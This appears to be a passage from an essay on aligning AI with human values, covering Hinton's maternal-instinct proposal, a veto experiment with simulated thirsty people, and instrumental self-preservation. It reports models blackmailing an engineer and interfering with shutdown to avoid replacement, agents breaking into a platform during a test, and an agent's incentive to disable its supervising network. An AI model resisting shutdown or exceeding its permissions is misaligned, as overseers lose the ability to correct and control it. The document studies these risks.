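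Another difficulty is that people have been right to revise some of their values. Yudkowsky's example is slavery, which once seemed normal to many people, and he suspects that some practice common today will horrify later generations. Dearnaley replies that the willingness to reflect and change one's mind is also part of human nature. When evolved preferences no longer suit modern conditions, as with the taste for sugar, he wants machines to discuss with people what they would want if they knew more and thought faster. He therefore keeps a limited version of Yudkowsky's proposal, and he conceded to another commenter that it was an oversimplification to call his own proposal an alternative to it.

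Reconsidering only the values that have become harmful to those who hold them works for sugar, because most people who love sugar also want to avoid diabetes. It works less well for slavery, which made many owners rich. Abolitionists argued that enslaved people had the same claim to freedom as anyone else, and did not have to show that slavery reduced the owners' chances of leaving descendants. A machine that followed this rule could have left slavery alone. Yudkowsky's version does better here because it applies to all values, but it depends on people becoming kinder as they learn more, and he admitted that he was not sure they would.

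A machine could also influence the reflection it is supposed to predict. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* argues that people's values can change in legitimate and illegitimate ways, and that AI systems are increasingly able to affect those changes. Changing someone's values by patiently explaining the risks of diabetes seems legitimate, but bringing her to agree with the machine through months of flattery does not, even if she is content with the result. Telling the two apart requires a standard for good reflection, and the fact that reflection evolved does not provide one. Debunking arguments make the need for a standard more pressing, and Dale and Saad's *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* holds that solving the alignment problem requires addressing those arguments.

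Evolutionary explanations are easier to invent than to test. Dearnaley admits that much of the field consists of plausible "just-so" hypotheses. He says he is defining what machines should investigate, not claiming that anyone has the answers, and he expects the machines to do most of the research. Sarma, Safron and Hay (2018), in *Integrative Biological Simulation, Neuropsychology, and AI Safety*, call doubts about whether biological and psychological findings can be reproduced a key obstacle. They began collecting studies for other researchers to repeat. Sarma and Hay had also suggested a test in which a machine would infer goals separately from videos of humans and of other mammals, so that researchers could compare the results.

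Some unresolved disputes affect what a machine should do now. If young mothers are more likely to give up a newborn because they are poor and alone, a machine designed to serve them should help them find money and support. If selection has also made them more willing to wait for a later child, someone who accepts Dearnaley's definition might count that willingness among their values. The evidence does not yet separate these explanations, and it would be reckless to let a machine act on the second explanation.

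Developers already have to train their systems without a finished theory. Anthropic uses a document of about 20,000 words, known as Claude's constitution, which describes the values and character it wants its AI model Claude to have. In *Scaling Laws*, Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell (2026) discuss the document's direct role in training. Dearnaley praises it in *Constitutional AI Alignment* for explaining the reasons behind many of its decisions, which he thinks should help a model extend them to new situations.

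### Advising a parent

Suppose a 45-year-old woman has won a place on a two-year nursing course in another city, something she has wanted since she was twenty. Other children bullied her twelve-year-old son at his last school. He has just made his first close friends, and he begs her not to move. She asks an AI system whether she should go.

A machine built on Sarma and Hay's proposal would start by assuming that the mother cares deeply about her son and has a strong drive to explore and achieve things, and that he fears losing his friends. It would then ask why each of them holds their position. If she mainly wants to be a nurse and he mainly wants to keep his friends, a course nearer home might satisfy them both. If no such course exists, the machine cannot use the list of mammalian systems to decide whether her ambition or his fear should count for more. Observing other mothers might even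 mislead it, because if many of them give up such plans, it could wrongly infer that this woman owes her son the same sacrifice.

On Dearnaley's view, the machine should give the boy's interests the same weight as his mother's, even though she is the one asking. It should have no interest of its own in the answer, such as keeping her as a customer. It could rule out leaving the boy to look after himself, because nearly everyone would condemn that. Shared values may not settle whether moving or staying is better, in which case the machine should say so and leave the choice to her. If it were maximising fitness instead, it would give her career almost no weight except as a way of helping her son or other relatives, because at 45 she is unlikely to have more children, whereas he may have several.

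Yudkowsky designed his procedure for a machine acting on behalf of all humankind, but his account of Fred and the boxes fits her question well. The machine would look for facts that might change her mind, such as how other children have coped with a similar move. It might also ask whether she would be staying for her son's sake or because she was afraid of failing the course. Yudkowsky thought that someone helping a friend should not go beyond what the friend would readily agree to after hearing the explanation. A machine that followed this rule would tell her what it had found and accept her decision.

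Her son's volition is harder to work out. He wants to stay, but at twenty he might be glad that they moved, or still resent it. A baby's volition is harder still. Yudkowsky pointed out that a six-month-old's mind doesn't contain the idea of becoming an adult, which comes from genes and parents. A machine that extrapolated only the baby's own wishes might turn it into something that was never a normal child, so he wanted other people's wishes to count in what happens to infants. That seems right, but it means that adults have to judge what is good for a child, and one of them may be the parent whose interests conflict with the child's.

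Dearnaley and Yudkowsky both want machines to be careful about closing off options, so either might favour renting out the family's flat for a year instead of selling it, which is sensible whichever of them is right about human values. But if the woman asks how much unhappiness she may cause her son for the sake of work she has always wanted, neither biology nor a prediction of her wishes is enough to answer her. The machine's makers can have it set out the moral reasons on each side, or they can build in their own view of what parents owe their children, in which case they should tell her that the view is theirs.

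### Whether machines would reach similar norms

Perhaps nobody needs to give machines human values, because machines would arrive at similar ones themselves. Sekatskaya (2026) considers this possibility in *Against Coercion*, comparing it to convergent evolution, in which unrelated species develop similar traits because they face similar problems, such as the streamlined bodies of sharks and dolphins. Similarly, any group of intelligent agents that have to cooperate might adopt a rule against killing its own members, since groups without one tend to die out. Artificial agents could inherit such norms from human writing and their training, or arrive at them because following them is rational.

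Sekatskaya says that this holds only as long as cooperation benefits both sides. Under the rule for returning favours, a machine does better to help people when wb is greater than c, where w is the chance of meeting again, b is the value of people's help to the machine, and c is what the machine gives up by helping them. Suppose that w is 0.9 and c is 1. If b is 3, wb is 2.7 and the machine does better to cooperate. If the machine learns to do nearly everything for itself, so that b falls to 1.05, wb is 0.945 and it does better not to cooperate.

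A machine might also be able to delete its concern for people by rewriting itself. Sekatskaya replies with the example of a pill that would make people stop caring about babies. Most people would refuse it, even for a reward, because they care about babies now. An artificial agent that identified with its concern for humans might refuse to delete it for the same reason. This is a good answer if the agent already has that concern, but it does not show that cooperation would produce the concern in the first place.

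Her example also shows a limit of the convergence argument. People care about babies largely because they descend from mammals whose young would have died without care, not because babies are useful partners. Artificial agents that dealt only with each other might learn to keep promises and share resources fairly, but they would have no helpless young to look after. Their norms might protect a nurse who could do something for them in return, but not the abandoned newborn she was holding.

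## Whether a designed agent should care like a parent or value itself

If artificial agents are unlikely to develop concern for the helpless by cooperating with one another, their makers could try to build it in. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, has argued since August 2025 that they must. He thinks people can live safely with machines more intelligent than themselves only if the machines care about them as a mother cares about her baby.

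### Hinton's argument

Hinton made the proposal at an industry conference in Las Vegas. Rogelberg (2025), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*, reports his prediction that any smart AI agent will soon adopt two subgoals, to stay alive and to get more control. That November, as Balogh (2026) notes in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, he said that people have to make AI care about them more than it cares about itself. His argument is roughly this:

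1. AI systems will become more intelligent than people.
2. An intelligent agent will try to survive and gain control, whatever its goal.
3. People cannot keep such an agent submissive by force.
4. The only known case of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one is a baby and its mother.
5. Developers can make a machine care about people as she cares about her baby.
6. A machine that cares about people will not want to stop.
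7. So developers should build machines that care about people more than about themselves.

Many AI researchers share the forecast in the first premise. The third premise is less obvious, since guards of ordinary intelligence can hold a brilliant prisoner if they control the doors. But people want intelligent machines to run things for them, and a machine that runs the power supply is hard to lock up. Hinton wants other safeguards in addition to maternal feeling. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) reports that he wants independent evaluators to test AI models. *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in October 2026 he joined 400 scientists who called for a global AI containment body.

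The fourth premise is overstated. A baby can make its mother get up at night, but she decides what it eats, where it sleeps and when it stops nursing. There are also other cases of less capable people influencing more capable ones. A woman may follow the wishes of her father, who has dementia. Voters direct officials who know more than they do, though this depends on voters being able to remove them.

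TechCentral.ie reports that Hinton prefers AI mothers to AI assistants because people can fire an assistant but not their mother. This is an odd advantage, since courts do take children away from dangerous mothers. They can do so because the state is more powerful than the mother. Nobody would have that power over a superintelligent machine, so its makers would have to be sure beforehand that it would care for people.

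Entrepreneur reports that Hinton did not know how to give a machine such instincts. Greater intelligence would help it understand what people want. In one of his examples, a moderately intelligent agent that has to reduce carbon dioxide decides to get rid of people, while a very smart one sees that people wanted a better world to live in. But an agent could understand what people want and still not care, as a confidence trickster might.

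In the sixth premise, Hinton expects only that most caring machines would keep their maternal instinct. Sekatskaya's example of the pill that would make people stop caring about babies supports him, but "most" may not be enough. If each of 1,000 such machines had an independent 0.1 per cent chance of losing its concern in a given year, there would be about a 63 per cent chance that at least one would lose it that year. The others might restrain it, if they noticed in time. A motive can also fade without anyone choosing to lose it, as a mother rat's preference for her pups over cocaine does within days. EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People* reports that in October 2026 Hinton questioned whether a protective drive could last in systems that can change their own code.

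Other critics dislike the word "maternal". TechCentral.ie called the proposal sexist for assuming that care is feminine. Harrison Dupré, in *The “Godfather of AI” Has a Bizarre Plan to Save Humanity*, objects that mothers often learn to love their babies over time rather than by an instinct present from birth. Both are fair criticisms of the wording, but Hinton's argument depends only on the fact that parents usually come to care for their children. Fathers and adoptive parents also become devoted to children, and Hinton has acknowledged that social pressure affects mothers too.

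### Instincts or guardrails

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, replied that Hinton had described a simplified version of LeCun's own proposal, objective-driven AI. According to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*, developers would build systems that can act only to achieve specific goals, within fixed limits or "guardrails". LeCun's guardrails include subservience to humans, empathy, and simple rules such as not swinging an arm near people while holding a kitchen knife. He thinks they would work in a machine as instincts do in an animal.

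The two proposals differ more than LeCun suggests, because a good mother does not obey her baby. If a toddler asks for a kitchen knife, subservience favors handing it over, while empathy favors putting it out of reach. LeCun's machine needs a rule for which comes first, and neither guardrail can supply it, as C. S. Lewis argued about conflicting instincts. Hinton's machine would presumably put the knife away, which is reassuring with a toddler but would be less so if it treated an adult cook the same way.

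Engineers can test simple rules one at a time, but the rules will sometimes be wrong. For example, a robot that never swings its arm near people could not knock a child out of the path of a car.

LeCun also pointed out that parental instincts lead people and other animals to protect helpless creatures of other species, even ones they might otherwise eat. This supports Hinton's argument, because people would not be a machine's offspring. But the instinct doesn't always protect those creatures, since many people who find lambs adorable still eat them.

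### Whether care needs a body

The philosopher Paul Thagard thinks Hinton's proposal is implausible. According to TechCentral.ie, he argues that maternal instincts depend on chemistry, physiology and neural mechanisms that computers lack. In his view, machines could at best simulate caring, which would not guarantee how they behave when their incentives change.

Thagard may be right that a computer cannot feel tenderness. Voles can bond without a working oxytocin receptor, but they are living animals with many other chemical signals, so they don't show that a computer could feel it. People's safety, however, depends on what a machine does. Concern for someone can guide behaviour even when the usual feeling is missing, as when a depressed mother looks after her baby out of duty. She too has a body, though, so the same may not be true of a machine.

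The worry about incentives is more serious. Briefly's *Empathic Solutions to Artificial Intelligence Problems?* agrees with Thagard but adds that biochemistry is not the only issue, because simulated emotion is strategic. A system that is kind only for the rewards may stop when something else brings more. Having a body doesn't guarantee steady care either, since human mothers also respond to changes in their circumstances. The best evidence that a machine or a person cares is how they act when caring requires sacrifice.

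### Whose mother, and for how long

If developers copied parental care closely, they would also copy its limits. On Hrdy's account, a mother's commitment to a newborn depends partly on how much help she has, so a machine with the same disposition might abandon people who had become too much trouble. Developers could leave that condition out, but they would then be building a kind of care that no mammal has, and the devotion of real mothers would be weaker evidence that it would work.

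Parental care is also partial. If a machine treats its user as its baby, it may put that user ahead of people with greater needs. If it treats all of humankind as its baby, it has to care for more than eight billion people who often disagree, and it cannot work out who should come first from love alone. Hinton hopes that countries will cooperate because they all want AI to support people and not replace them. They might agree on that and still each want a machine that favours its own citizens.

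A devoted machine could also do too much for people. The computer scientist Stuart Russell uses the term "human enfeeblement" for the danger that, as machines take over more work, people may lose the knowledge they need to maintain their civilisation. Rousse (2026), in *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI*, thinks people could lose something more important, the ability to care about things themselves. Rousse describes care as a set of skills that need practice, including noticing what matters, putting it into words, making commitments without a guarantee of success, and keeping those commitments with other people. Suppose a man quarrels with his sister and has an AI system write his apology. The letter may be better than one he would have written, but he gets no practice in working out what he is sorry for.

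Rousse draws on the psychologist Alison Gopnik, who proposed in *Presidential Column* that AI researchers should learn from caregivers. In her view, a good caregiver supports a child's growing ability to act independently instead of aiming at a fixed result. The writer Brian Christian adds that carers often go against what someone wants in the moment for that person's own good.

Christian's point shows where Hinton's comparison is weakest. A mother overrules a two-year-old because he cannot yet judge for himself, and she overrules him less each year. Adults can already judge for themselves, but compared with a superintelligent machine they would always be like children. Hinton acknowledged this danger in September 2026, when he said that an AI much smarter than people would often take control away from them, even if it were very benevolent, because that would be the way to get things done.

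If people have equal moral standing, as Thomas Hill argued, a woman may run her own life even if someone else could run it better. A machine that looked after her would therefore have to respect her decisions as well as care about her welfare. Parental care is a poor model for that respect because it evolved to protect young that could not make such decisions.

### An experiment with thirsty people

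In November 2026, Csaba Balogh of Semmelweis University in Hungary tested whether a machine's concern for people could last when neglecting them became more rewarding. He first proved that an agent will learn exactly the same behaviour whatever counts as harm to other people, if it learns only from its own reward and that reward does not depend on what happens to them. Someone therefore has to supply the concern for people from outside.

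Balogh's simulated world contains a few people who get thirsty. When one of them asks for water, the agent has two steps to bring it. The agent can also work on its own task for a reward. Bringing clean water earns it a token of thanks worth 3. If the water is poisoned, the agent can spend a step replacing it.

A second neural network, which Balogh calls the mother, trains the agent and then leaves. The design has three parts:

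- A fixed scale grades what happens to the person: 1 for relief or no harm, 0.2 for a missed request and 0 for poisoning.
- A learned measure grades each action by the worst harm it could lead to if the agent then acts as well as possible. The agent's own reward has no influence on this measure.
- A veto removes every action that scores below one half, and the agent chooses the most rewarding action that remains. If every action scores below one half, it has to take one with the highest score.

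Suppose the water is poisoned and two steps remain. If the agent spends the first step on its own task, it harms no one yet, but on the last step it must either give poisoned water or miss the request. Working on the task therefore scores only 0.2 on the measure. Replacing the water scores 1 and is the only action the veto allows.

A gentler method would halve the value of harmful actions, so that the agent usually prefers to help. Balogh shows why this can fail. In one case, helping is worth 3 to the agent now and about 31 in later rewards, or about 34 in total. Neglecting the person to do its own task is worth 1 now and the same 31 later. If someone adds a bonus J for neglect, the halved value of neglect is (J + 32)/2, which exceeds 34 once J is more than about 36. With a multiplier of one hundredth, the bonus has to exceed 3,391, and with one millionth about 34 million, but some bonus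 is always large enough. A fixed penalty has the same weakness unless developers know how large the agent's rewards can become and set the penalty high enough.

Hinton's demand that a machine care more about people than about itself has a similar weakness. A machine with a welfare trade-off ratio of ten would still harm a person if its own gain were more than ten times the harm.

In the main test of the veto, Balogh trained the agent with two people, removed the mother and moved the agent to a world with four people. He then raised the reward for the agent's own task from 2 to 60 while it kept learning. In all five runs, harm stayed at the lowest level possible in that world. In a later experiment, he also let the agent's internal representation of situations change, and added a second world in which it could harm people by saying a certain word. He compared three ways of choosing actions,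 testing each from the same 162 starting points.

| Limit on the agent's choices | Starts that led to avoidable harm | Average reward to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Learned measure with a veto | 0 | 22.7 |
| Veto on immediate harm only | 18 | 35.5 |
| None | 144 | 68.7 |

The agents with the learned measure gave up about two thirds of the reward an unrestricted agent earned. This is good evidence that an artificial agent can keep putting people first while it learns other things, at least in a world this small.

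The result has considerable limits. Balogh supplied the scale of harm and an accurate model of the world. The guarantee fails if two people can ask for water at once, or if the water can run out, because the agent's categories then leave out distinctions that matter. The measure also has to be learned from what actually happens to people. When Balogh mixed in a source in which every action was labelled harmless, the agent's judgements held when that source had 35 per cent of the weight, but at 40 per cent the guarantee failed after 27 steps.

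An earlier version failed the test that Balogh had registered in advance. One of the pass marks was impossible to meet, but the agent also failed in one of the five runs, where it kept neglecting people it could have helped, because its measure counted only immediate harm.

Balogh's experiment leaves two of Hinton's worries untested. Balogh made neglect more rewarding but did not make the agent more intelligent. He also assumed that the agent could not alter the veto, so the experiment cannot show whether a caring machine would choose to keep caring. The veto protected the thirsty people but not the network that trained the agent, and a machine can protect the people it serves without accepting supervision. When Balogh gave the agent a way to switch that network off, it had an incentive to do so whenever the thanks for helping were worth less than about 82 per cent of the reward for its own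 task.

Balogh calls the agent's disposition care, but the veto is more like one of LeCun's guardrails than a mother's love. A mother may let her eight-year-old wait for a drink while she finishes a call to the hospital. In the simulation, the agent can always put the thirsty person first without hurting anyone because nobody else needs its own task done, but real machines usually do work that other people need.

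### Why a machine might try to keep running

Hinton's second premise, that an intelligent agent will try to survive whatever its goal, does not depend on a fear of death. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (Mossakowski and Grass, 2026) attributes the idea to Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom, who argued that agents with very different goals will tend to adopt some of the same subgoals, including surviving, acquiring resources and keeping their goals unchanged.

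Suppose an agent's only goal is a cure for a disease, and it has a 60 per cent chance of finding one if it keeps running. If its makers shut it down and nobody continues the work, the chance of a cure falls to 10 per cent, so the agent has a reason to avoid being shut down. If they replace it with a better system that has an 80 per cent chance, it has a reason to welcome the change. The agent values its survival only as a means to the cure, like a mother who wants to live only for her son's sake.

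Hinton is right that most goals give an agent some reason to keep existing, but the agent need not act on that reason. If its goals include letting people stop it, resisting them would defeat one of those goals. Concern for people could make an agent more likely to resist. A mother would fight anyone who tried to take her away from her baby, and a machine that loved people the way she loves her baby might resist being shut down because it believed they needed it.

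Language models may also pick up the motive from the human writing they learn from, since most people in it want to live. Mossakowski and Grass compare this to Freud's id, the part of the mind that contains instinctive drives. A model has no biological drives, but the human drives expressed in its training text can influence its output. Mossakowski and Grass consider the instrumental motive the harder problem, because developers cannot remove it just by improving the training data.

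The two explanations sometimes predict different behaviour. A model that resists only so that it can finish a task should stop resisting if someone else will finish it equally well, but a model imitating a frightened person might go on pleading.

### What models have done

eWeek's *Godfather of AI Proposes Maternal Programming Amid Dire Warnings for Humanity* mentions a 2025 test in which a model tried to blackmail an engineer over an affair to avoid being replaced. Anthropic then put 16 models from several developers in similar invented situations. Many of them sometimes chose blackmail, and some did so even when the planned replacement did not conflict with the goal they had been pursuing. That looks more like a motive taken from human stories than a purely instrumental one. But the situations left the models few other ways to avoid replacement, and they read rather like the plot of a thriller,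 so they may have encouraged the models to play a part.

Also in 2025, the research group Palisade gave models easy math problems and warned them partway through that they were about to be shut down. OpenAI's o3 interfered with the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. When Palisade instructed it to allow the shutdown, it interfered in 7. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind repeated the test and found that the resistance disappeared when the instructions made clear that shutdown took priority over finishing the problems. This suggests that the models were mostly trying to complete their task. Palisade later reported that some newer models still interfered despite explicit instructions, so unclear wording doesn't fully explain the resistance.

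An agent can also behave dangerously without trying to preserve itself. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a security test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hinton pointed to the attack when he argued that present systems mainly try to achieve whatever goal people give them. In August, the evaluator METR found that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored. If so, an agent with no self-regard might have done the same.

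### What developers want

The 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's counterpart to Claude's constitution, forbids models from pursuing self-preservation or avoiding shutdown as an end in itself. Other parts of the document cover what a model may do to finish a task.

The constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 allows Claude to disagree with the people who oversee it and refuse to take part in something it thinks is wrong, but not to lie to them or use sabotage to prevent them from correcting it or shutting it down. Anthropic says it does not know whether Claude has moral status. It wants Claude to have a secure sense of its own worth that does not depend on approval, and to help people out of generosity, not servility. It encourages Claude to think about what memory and continuity mean for something like itself, without assuming that human fears apply.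 Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned) of the models it has released, except in extreme cases.

Anthropic is trying to give Claude self-worth without a drive for self-preservation that would override human oversight. People can have self-worth without such a drive, like a martyr who would rather die than lie about her faith. It is much less certain that training can separate the two in a model that has learned from human writing, where they usually occur together. Documents describing Anthropic's aim are evidence of what the company wants, not of what its models will do.

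### An agent with or without self-regard

An agent that did not value itself would have one less reason to resist people. Dearnaley's view of AI as a tool supports this design. The agent would still need to protect itself, because a rescue robot destroyed by fire cannot carry anyone out, but it could value its survival only as a means to its task. Developers would then also have to make it accept being shut down when it still had useful work to do.

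Mossakowski and Grass think control will not be enough if an AI system becomes what they call a subject, a being with a continuing identity, its own norms and direct knowledge of its own mind. They propose that people gradually give such a system more independence, as parents do with a child, and eventually negotiate with it. They also warn that trying to control it could provoke the conflict people fear.

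This is a reasonable warning about a machine that already minds being controlled, but a poor argument for building one. Developers who gave a machine a strong wish for independence and then restrained it would create the conflict themselves. If machines acquire that wish from human writing anyway, people may have to negotiate with them whether or not they intended to.

The moral case for some self-regard depends on whether machines have interests. Hinton thinks AI systems are already conscious, according to Big Technology's *Nobel Prize Winner Geoffrey Hinton on AI*, though many researchers disagree. Hill's deferential wife makes the mistake of undervaluing interests she has. A machine that happily puts everyone else first may seem just as servile, but if it has no wish to continue and loses nothing when it stops, it makes no mistake by not caring about its survival. If it can suffer, however,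 both the machine and its makers would be wrong to think that its suffering does not matter.

It seems better not to give a machine a fear of death, whether or not it is conscious. If it is not conscious, the fear would make it more dangerous and do it no good. If it is conscious, its makers would be creating a being that dreads what they intend to do to it. They could also copy it a million times, and if each copy wanted to go on living and had a right to, people might have to keep all of them running.

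Whether a designed agent should value itself is harder to decide, because a belief about one's own worth can be true or false, and nobody knows which such beliefs would be true of a machine. If developers trained a model to insist that it matters, or that it doesn't, they could no longer learn anything about the question by asking the model.
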